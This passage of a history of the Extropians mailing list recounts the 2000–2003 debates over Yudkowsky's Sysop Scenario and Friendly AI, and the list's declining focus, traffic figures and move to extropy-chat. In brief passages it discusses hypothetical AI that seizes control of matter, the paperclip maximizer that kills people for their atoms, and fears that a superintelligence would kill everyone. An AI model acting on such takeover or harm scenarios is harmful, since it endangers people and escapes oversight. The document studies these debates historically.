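Many extropians were less bothered by the theory of goals than by what Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to do. In his "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network, a single AI would control matter at the lowest level and prevent anyone from harming anyone else without consent. People could otherwise do as they liked. This was unpopular on a list full of libertarians. Alex Bokov proposed an alternative called Earthweb, a network of linked human minds that he thought would be easier to build and friendly by definition. Yudkowsky replied that Earthweb would be only as friendly as it was smart.

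On 3 August 2001, Sandberg replied to Brian Atkins, who had asked what stable future there could be except a Sysop (an AI ruler) or death for everyone, given that a single person with advanced nanotechnology might kill the rest. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg answered that "stable states are dead states". He preferred a society that kept changing, in which disasters happened and people developed countermeasures. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can know what everyone wants. He argued that the Sysop would need to process about as much information as the whole society, and would have to grow as that society became more complex. He added that no finite computation can identify every threat, so the Sysop would have to forbid a great deal or let some dangers through.

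Brian Atkins replied point by point. He compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which rules some things out without limiting what people build on top of it. He said the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the cleverest being it protected, and could send copies of itself wherever they were needed. It could simulate anything smaller than itself to find out what that thing did.

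The last claim is wrong in general, because a simulation shows only what a program has done so far. The comparison with the Constitution is also generous, since people can amend a constitution, whereas Atkins left any change of mind to the AI. But Sandberg's alternative works only if each disaster leaves enough people alive to respond to it, and Atkins was asking about disasters that wouldn't. Atkins also mentioned that the Institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier. It now used the term "Transition Guide".

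On 6 December Yudkowsky gave up on the Sysop Scenario. Bradbury had complained of "overlords" granting favours, and Yudkowsky replied in capital letters that the scenario had nothing to do with Friendly AI, the Singularity or the Institute. He blamed an instinct to see any powerful mind as a tribal chief, and concluded, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." In another post in the thread he called the Sysop a prediction, not a decision. This was a retreat as well as a clarification, since in September 2000 he had told Leitl that building a Sysop was the best world he could attempt to create. His explanation about tribal chiefs also didn't apply to Sandberg's argument, which was about information.

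In June 2002, in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Leitl told Yudkowsky that he trusted nobody "who goes on two legs" to build a self-improving AI, and that enforcing any ethics absolutely was evil in itself. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between threatening a gunman with prison and preventing the gun from firing, except that the second worked better. He added that if Leitl had a good argument, a Friendly AI would recognize it. That last reply assumes that the AI already works as intended, which Leitl had denied.

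Yudkowsky did better when he asked how Leitl would enforce a ban on such research. He expected a ban to slow universities and charities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. Leitl admitted he had no specific scenario.

### Fast or gradual growth

Yudkowsky designed for an AI that would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence very quickly. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Webmind, expected a machine that would improve slowly while working within the human economy. In October 2000 Yudkowsky hoped to change Goertzel's mind, or at least persuade him to prepare for the faster case. The advice to prepare was sensible, since extra precautions would do little harm if growth turned out to be slow.

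In May 2001 Samantha Atkins objected that the fast path assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'". Yudkowsky responded by describing the slow path as one on which AI reaches human level and then stays there for fifty years, a view few people held. Hanson had framed the dispute more usefully in September 1998, when he challenged Yudkowsky to say which known growth processes, such as the evolution of life or the recent growth of the world economy, he would accept as analogies for the explosion he predicted. They returned to the question in 2008, and the Institute later published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson still disagreed in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

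### Which list had the argument

The argument ran on both the Extropians list and SL4 for at least two years. Goertzel and Yudkowsky traded comments on SL4 in 2000, and Yudkowsky told the Extropians list about them. In December 2001 he abandoned the Sysop on the Extropians list, and subscribers to SL4 argued about it there. He explained the design on SL4 in June 2002, the same month as his long quarrel with Leitl. The Extropy Institute let SL4 use its chat server, and in November 2002 Yudkowsky was still inviting Extropians to the monthly chat (*SL4 CHAT*, 2002). SL4's website later noted "considerable overlap" between the people in the two groups' chat rooms.

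The lists came to specialise, with SL4 taking more of the engineering discussion. In March 2002 Goertzel posted a draft there, in *Novamente goal system* (2002), describing how his next AI would have a goal very close to Yudkowsky's Friendliness. Two months later Yudkowsky told him, in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, that he saw no great difficulty in keeping such a goal stable as long as the AI got feedback, even from a programmer pressing a yes/no button. The Extropians list kept more of the argument over whether anyone should build such an AI.

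By 2003 some of the political argument had also left the Extropians list. That May, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) accused the Institute of ignoring the role politics would have to play in making AI safe. Yudkowsky sent his reply to SL4 and to a list for AI researchers, but not to the Extropians list.

### What became of the design, and of the disagreement

Yudkowsky soon abandoned the 2001 design. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that the AI aim instead for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. His example was someone who chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. In the sense that matters, the person wants box B. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he explained that his earlier work had been too vague. It described in words how a well-meaning mind would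 reason, but he had come to believe that only a mathematically precise theory could show whether a machine would keep its goals while rewriting itself. Samantha Atkins had asked for that kind of detail in 2000.

In January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI again online. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project. The 2001 design depended on programmers building an AI's goals as a structure they could inspect and correct. Today's language models instead acquire their behaviour in training, and he regards them as black boxes that nobody can align reliably enough. He expects a superintelligence built by such methods to kill everyone, and he wants a treaty similar to the ban he once mocked Leitl for proposing. More's views have changed much less, and he still stresses the danger of going without advanced AI.

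Sandberg's current view is harder to determine from Mindplex's account, which mostly groups him with the other participants. They preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. Sandberg had taken a similar position in 2001, when he preferred evolving countermeasures to a Sysop. He and Yudkowsky agreed that one of them may have invented the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that kills people because it has another use for their atoms, not because it hates them.

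## Lost focus, departures and the move to extropy-chat, 2000 to 2003

The arguments over Joy and Friendly AI made up only part of the Extropians list's traffic in these years, and some members thought that part was shrinking. They complained about jokes and about posts on gun control and the day's headlines, and several of the people who had made the list worth reading stopped posting. The list stayed active, though, with traffic peaking in 2001, more than a year after technology shares began to fall, and then dropping by about a quarter.

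### How many messages

The archive's running count also gives daily averages over longer periods. Smith's post about Joy's essay, on 13 March 2000, is number 54,685. A post by John Marlow on 26 April 2001 is number 82,127. Subscribers therefore sent 27,442 messages in 409 days:

27,442 / 409 ≈ 67 a day

The same calculation for other pairs of messages, beginning with More's plan to split the list in 1998, gives these figures:

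| Period | Messages | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1998 to 17 June 1999 | 15,088 | 384 | 39 |
| 17 June 1999 to 13 March 2000 | 15,299 | 270 | 57 |
| 13 March 2000 to 26 April 2001 | 27,442 | 409 | 67 |
| 26 April to 3 October 2001 | 11,330 | 160 | 71 |
| 3 October 2001 to 8 February 2002 | 7,926 | 128 | 62 |
| 8 February to 3 June 2002 | 5,868 | 115 | 51 |
| 3 June to 5 November 2002 | 8,410 | 155 | 54 |
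| 5 November to 31 December 2002 | 2,473 | 56 | 44 |
| 1 January to 11 April 2003 | 6,250 | 101 | 62 |
| 11 April to 3 August 2003 | 6,136 | 114 | 54 |

These figures are estimates. The archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages, or 53 a day, well below the average of 67 for that period. August may have been a slow month, or the numbering may run a little ahead of the true count. It can't run far ahead, because the count stood at 118,134 on the last day of 2002, restarted for 2003, and had reached 12,386 by early August. The total, 130,520, matches the roughly 130,000 messages in the searchable copy of the archive.

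For most of 2002, the list was nearly as busy as in the second half of 1999 and much busier than in 1998.

### What people posted about

In April 2001 Brian Atkins complained that "newbies, trolls, and gibbering incompetents" had made the list almost unusable. Neal Blaikie told him to ignore the posts he disliked. Atkins replied that most bad posters never notice when people ignore them, and he listed 26 subject lines from early in the 1996 archive and 26 recent ones. The older set included "Controlling AI", "Strange Matter as Planetary Warfare" and "The Great Filter", Hanson's name for whatever stops most life from spreading through space. The recent ones included "Gun Control & Crime", "Re: Fluoridation?" and "Dead Chickens: The Cluck Stops Here". Atkins called the list "little more than a current events chat list", but then conceded that it still had plenty of good threads.

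The comparison is suggestive but not rigorous. Atkins said he picked the lines at random, but he chose them by hand, and four of the 26 from 1996 come from one thread. Anyone could have drawn either kind of set from the August 2000 index, which includes "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs", the slogan of Hanson's plan to guide policy with betting markets, as well as "the Root Beer Challenge" and a thread of anagrams of Yudkowsky's name.

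Sandberg made a more careful count that autumn. On 5 October 2001 he posted nothing, to avoid distorting the result, and sorted every message by its relevance to extropianism or transhumanism. Of the 117 posts he counted, nine were plainly extropian, 22 were somewhat related (he included ways of treating motion sickness), and 83 were neither. That leaves three posts unaccounted for, too few to affect the result. Most of the 83 dealt with politics, terrorism, religion, the meanings of words, technical details or banter. Sandberg did not object to politics itself, but he found that almost nobody applied extropian ideas to it, and the opinions were what he would expect on any other list. Many of the most extropian posts were copies of things published elsewhere. He would have put a post by Jaron Lanier, a leading critic of the movement, in the top category, but it appeared the day after his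 count.

Sandberg's sample covered a single day, less than four weeks after the September 11 attacks, and he acknowledged that the news and his own silence might have skewed it. Some of the noise was people congratulating Bradbury on his birthday. Still, Sandberg classified everything instead of choosing examples, so his count is the best evidence of how members used the list.

He concluded that the list had "no problem with list quality", because people can judge quality only when a discussion has a subject, and the list's discussions mostly had none. He described "a small extropians list embedded in a big noisy forum". Nine good posts a day would have been plenty in June 1994, when the whole list carried about three, but a reader in 2001 had to find them among a hundred others. Bradbury had given up on receiving the list by email at least a year earlier and browsed a web archive instead.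 Friends joined on his recommendation but soon left.

### Who left

In May 2000 one member, whose name is missing from the archived copy, looked through messages from two years before and listed 17 once-active members who had not posted for at least a month. They included Bostrom and Damien Sullivan, who had set up the Polymath list. The writer remarked that nobody notices when people leave an online group, because members can see who is talking but not who is listening. For the same reason, the people listed had not necessarily left. J. R. Molloy was posting again by September, and Bostrom came back the following May to announce his paper on extinction.

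*Please throttle back your posting!* (Molloy, 2000) quotes Sandberg's cheerful guess that many old-timers were missing because "they are out there doing stuff". Sandberg foresaw "a very similar risk" for himself.

James Rogers (2002) wrote in *Past Extropians* that members had always come and gone, partly because the list served as a school. People worked out their own version of extropian thought there, and once they had "graduated" the list had much less to offer them. But he said the number of "Old Guard Extropian Scholars" who took part had fallen to nearly zero. When Rogers joined, a few of them had kept pulling discussions back to extropian subjects, and this had taught him a good deal. He thought the people who now posted most cared about other things, so new members saw little extropian discussion and had no reason to stay.

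A month later he left too. Two technology ventures took up most of his time, and he no longer found the list interesting enough to spend the rest on it. He thanked its members warmly and credited one of them, Lee Daniel Crocker, with changing his mind about the death penalty. He did not accuse anyone of ruining the list, but wrote that communities change and that he had somehow ended up on the margins of this one.

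Rogers was right that the people who posted most had changed, and Sandberg's count from the previous autumn supports him, but "nearly zero" was an exaggeration. Yudkowsky and Leitl had their long quarrel over AI in the month Rogers left, and in May Yudkowsky had set up a monthly live chat for the list, modelled on SL4's, because nobody else was doing it (*CHAT*, Yudkowsky 2002).

### Why the focus went

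Graduation explains why individual members left but not why the list declined, because people had been leaving since the early 1990s and others had replaced them. New people were still arriving. In *Hello everyone*, Russo (2000) described finding the Institute through a link on Slashdot, a technology news site, and reacting to the Principles with "Wow!" In September 2001 Lorrey welcomed an MIT freshman who had come across transhumanism while preparing a presentation for a genetics course. The list was attracting the right sort of people but failing to turn them into its next core group. Rogers's account of how the old core group used to do this is the most convincing part of his message, though he offered no figures.

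The list had begun to lose focus before September 11, and the attacks made the problem worse. Atkins had complained in April 2001. On 1 September, subscribers disagreed about what the list was for. One described it as a forum for people interested in the work of Kurzweil, Minsky, Drexler and Moravec, among others. Tim Maroney replied that in that case perhaps he should leave, since he considered everyone named except Minsky a bad science fiction writer. Between 1 and 25 September the list averaged about 82 messages a day, well above its usual rate, and terrorism was one of the main subjects in Sandberg's count.

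Another explanation Lorrey gave Atkins was that many of the subjects of 1996 had since become news or got caught up in politics. One of the subject lines Atkins disliked supports this. It was about Dennis Tito, who was about to become the first space tourist, and a few years earlier a thread on holidays in orbit would have counted as speculation about the future. Lorrey added that he, Burch and others were deliberately turning to activism because opponents of technology were a huge threat to everything the list had been discussing. Lorrey's reasons account for some of the headlines and much of the politics, but not for fluoridation or the anagrams.

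Rival lists drew away some of the best material. Many people belonged to both SL4 and the Extropians list, so the older list lost their attention more than their membership. The trouble may also have been common to open lists of that age. In November 2001, Rodger (2001) reported that the Cypherpunks list had lost its original home. Its co-founder John Gilmore, who was no longer willing to host it, wrote that it had "degenerated a long time ago" and that he had no idea why more than 500 people still received it.

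### Did the dot-com bust do it?

The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares peaked on 10 March 2000, three days before Smith's message. By the time Atkins complained in April 2001, it had lost more than half its value, yet people posted to the list more often over those thirteen months. Traffic fell from late 2001, but the list was slightly busier between June and November 2002 than it had been that spring, even though the Nasdaq reached its lowest point in October.

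The list could have lost some readers in the bust. In January 2001 a dot-com worker wrote in Salon (2001) that a friend had lost her bookmarks and email addresses when her employer laid her off and locked her out of her computer. Anyone who read the Extropians list at a work address could have dropped off it in the same way. But people without jobs also have more time to write emails. The averages don't show a large effect in either direction.

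The experiences of individual members don't fit the story well either. Goertzel's company, Webmind, closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described how the company had nearly run out of money several times since 1998, and how the crash had left investors unwilling to back a company whose goal was a thinking machine. Webmind was a clear casualty of the bust, but on 26 April Goertzel was posting to the list, telling Atkins how to save the list. Rogers left a year later because his start-ups were keeping him too busy.

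Money became a problem for the Singularity Institute. It had begun to accept donations only in April 2001, and Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship themselves. In November 2002 Atkins announced that "a long series of personal financial issues" had forced them to stop. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that the fellowship had paid $24,000 a year plus free housing, and that he would need about $32,000 to live as before. Another donor had given enough for four months. After that he planned to live on his savings, and then to look for a job that left him some energy for the work, which he said he would consider a failure. The Institute paid him grants in 2003 and 2004, so he evidently found support.

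There is no good evidence that the technology bust caused the list's decline. Atkins, Sandberg, Bradbury and Rogers gave many reasons for being unhappy with the Extropians list, and none of them blamed the bust. Falling technology shares may have caused the couple's difficulties, but neither Atkins nor Yudkowsky mentioned share prices. The announcement also concerned a different organisation and came after the list's traffic had dropped.

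### Attempts at repair

The Extropy Institute first tried to keep troublemakers out. By November 2000 it required new subscribers to give a telephone number, a home address and an email address. E. Shaun Russell, its operations officer, explained that people had recently abused the list, for instance with personal attacks. He was answering a woman named Olivia, who had waited a month to switch from the daily digest to ordinary delivery and then learned that the Institute wanted her postal address. She told him this was no way to win new members. By the end of 2001, according to a subscriber called cryofan, the Institute also refused free webmail accounts.

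These rules made it harder to join anonymously, but they did not restrain anyone already on the list. In July 2001 a newcomer reported an unfriendly message, and Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that one person was trying to drive new posters away.

Other changes were meant to help readers find the good posts. Javien, a company where McFadzean worked, built a web forum that grouped the list's messages by conversation and let readers rate them. Atkins doubted in advance that voluntary ratings would do much, because the worst posters would ignore a low score or be proud of it. That October Bradbury could not get the ratings to work, and he thought too few people used the forum for them to matter. He wanted to move social chat and news items to separate lists and leave the main one for "hard-core" topics.

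In December 2001 members discussed moving to the software behind Slashdot, where readers score one another's comments. Bradbury recognized that this would be difficult because the people who would have liked a website were those who couldn't cope with the volume of email, and they had already left. Leitl opposed the move. He argued that people with something worth saying preferred email because they could filter it and answer it with very few keystrokes. Slashdot, he said, was designed for the average male internet user.

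In April 2002 McFadzean opened a web board that avoided the choice. Posts on the board also went out to the list, and messages sent to the list appeared on the board, which held every message since July 1996. The board made the list easier to read and search, but it could not make the discussion more focused, because both carried the same messages.

Whitaker (2001), in *'exi-liberty' list created*, invited libertarians to a new list that was mostly about buying guns and training with them. An older offshoot, exi-freedom, already covered politics, but Whitaker was fed up with its owner, who seemed to be a Republican and sometimes got into long, fruitless arguments with members Whitaker respected. More objected only to the new list's name, because "exi" stood for the Extropy Institute, which did not sponsor the list. He wrote that if he, Burch and Vita-More started a list for extropian scuba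 divers, they would have to call it "extropians-scuba". Moving the gun enthusiasts elsewhere might have helped the main list, but it still had plenty of politics when Sandberg made his count two days after Whitaker's announcement.

### The move to extropy-chat

The list was still lively in its last year, averaging about 62 messages a day in the first months of 2003, when members were arguing about the war in Iraq. In April, Hughes posted the programme of a transhumanist conference, with Bostrom and Vita-More among the speakers (*Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, 2003). On 3 August, Grigg offered free copies of a new magazine about cryonics (*Physical Immortality magazine debut*, 2003). At least one more message followed, since the archive links Grigg's to a later one entitled "Why I think extropianism is hardly a new philosophy".

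The list seems to have moved for technical reasons. In March 2026, in the comments on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a veteran of both lists, apparently Adrian Tymes, recalled that the old one "ran into technical hiccups" and that its members then set it up again on a new platform. He was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and did not explain what had gone wrong. It is unclear who announced extropy-chat, or on what day. Tymes posted there in its first month and suspected that most of the old list's regulars did too.

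According to the same discussion, there is a gap of about a year and a half between the two lists' archives. Since the old archive runs to at least August 2003, the new one would begin in early 2005. But extropy-chat took over in 2003, so the gap between the lists themselves was at most five months.

The estimate of traffic on the new list also depends on the start date. The message in which Vita-More announced the Institute's closure, on 3 May 2006, is number 26,625 on extropy-chat. If the count began between August and December 2003, members sent an average of about 27 to 31 messages a day, roughly half the old rate, and the biggest fall in traffic came with the move or after it. If the count began only in 2005, the average was nearly 60 a day and traffic did not fall.

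The Institute's board had voted unanimously to close the Institute and had turned its website into a library of transhumanist writing. Vita-More's letter listed both email lists among the Institute's achievements. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* argued that the Institute's era had really ended a few years earlier. Its author had already told More and Vita-More that the Institute had essentially met its original goals, because radical life extension had moved from small forums to the evening news. Lorrey had given much the same reason for the list's loss of focus in 2001.

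Extropy-chat outlived the organisation that had owned it. By 2026 it had added about 126,000 messages to the searchable archive, nearly as many as the old list, but over about three times as long. Tymes, who was still a member, found that some of the talk had changed because some of the predictions had started to come true. He found discussing self-improving AI different now that there were arguably examples of it than when it was only a hypothesis.
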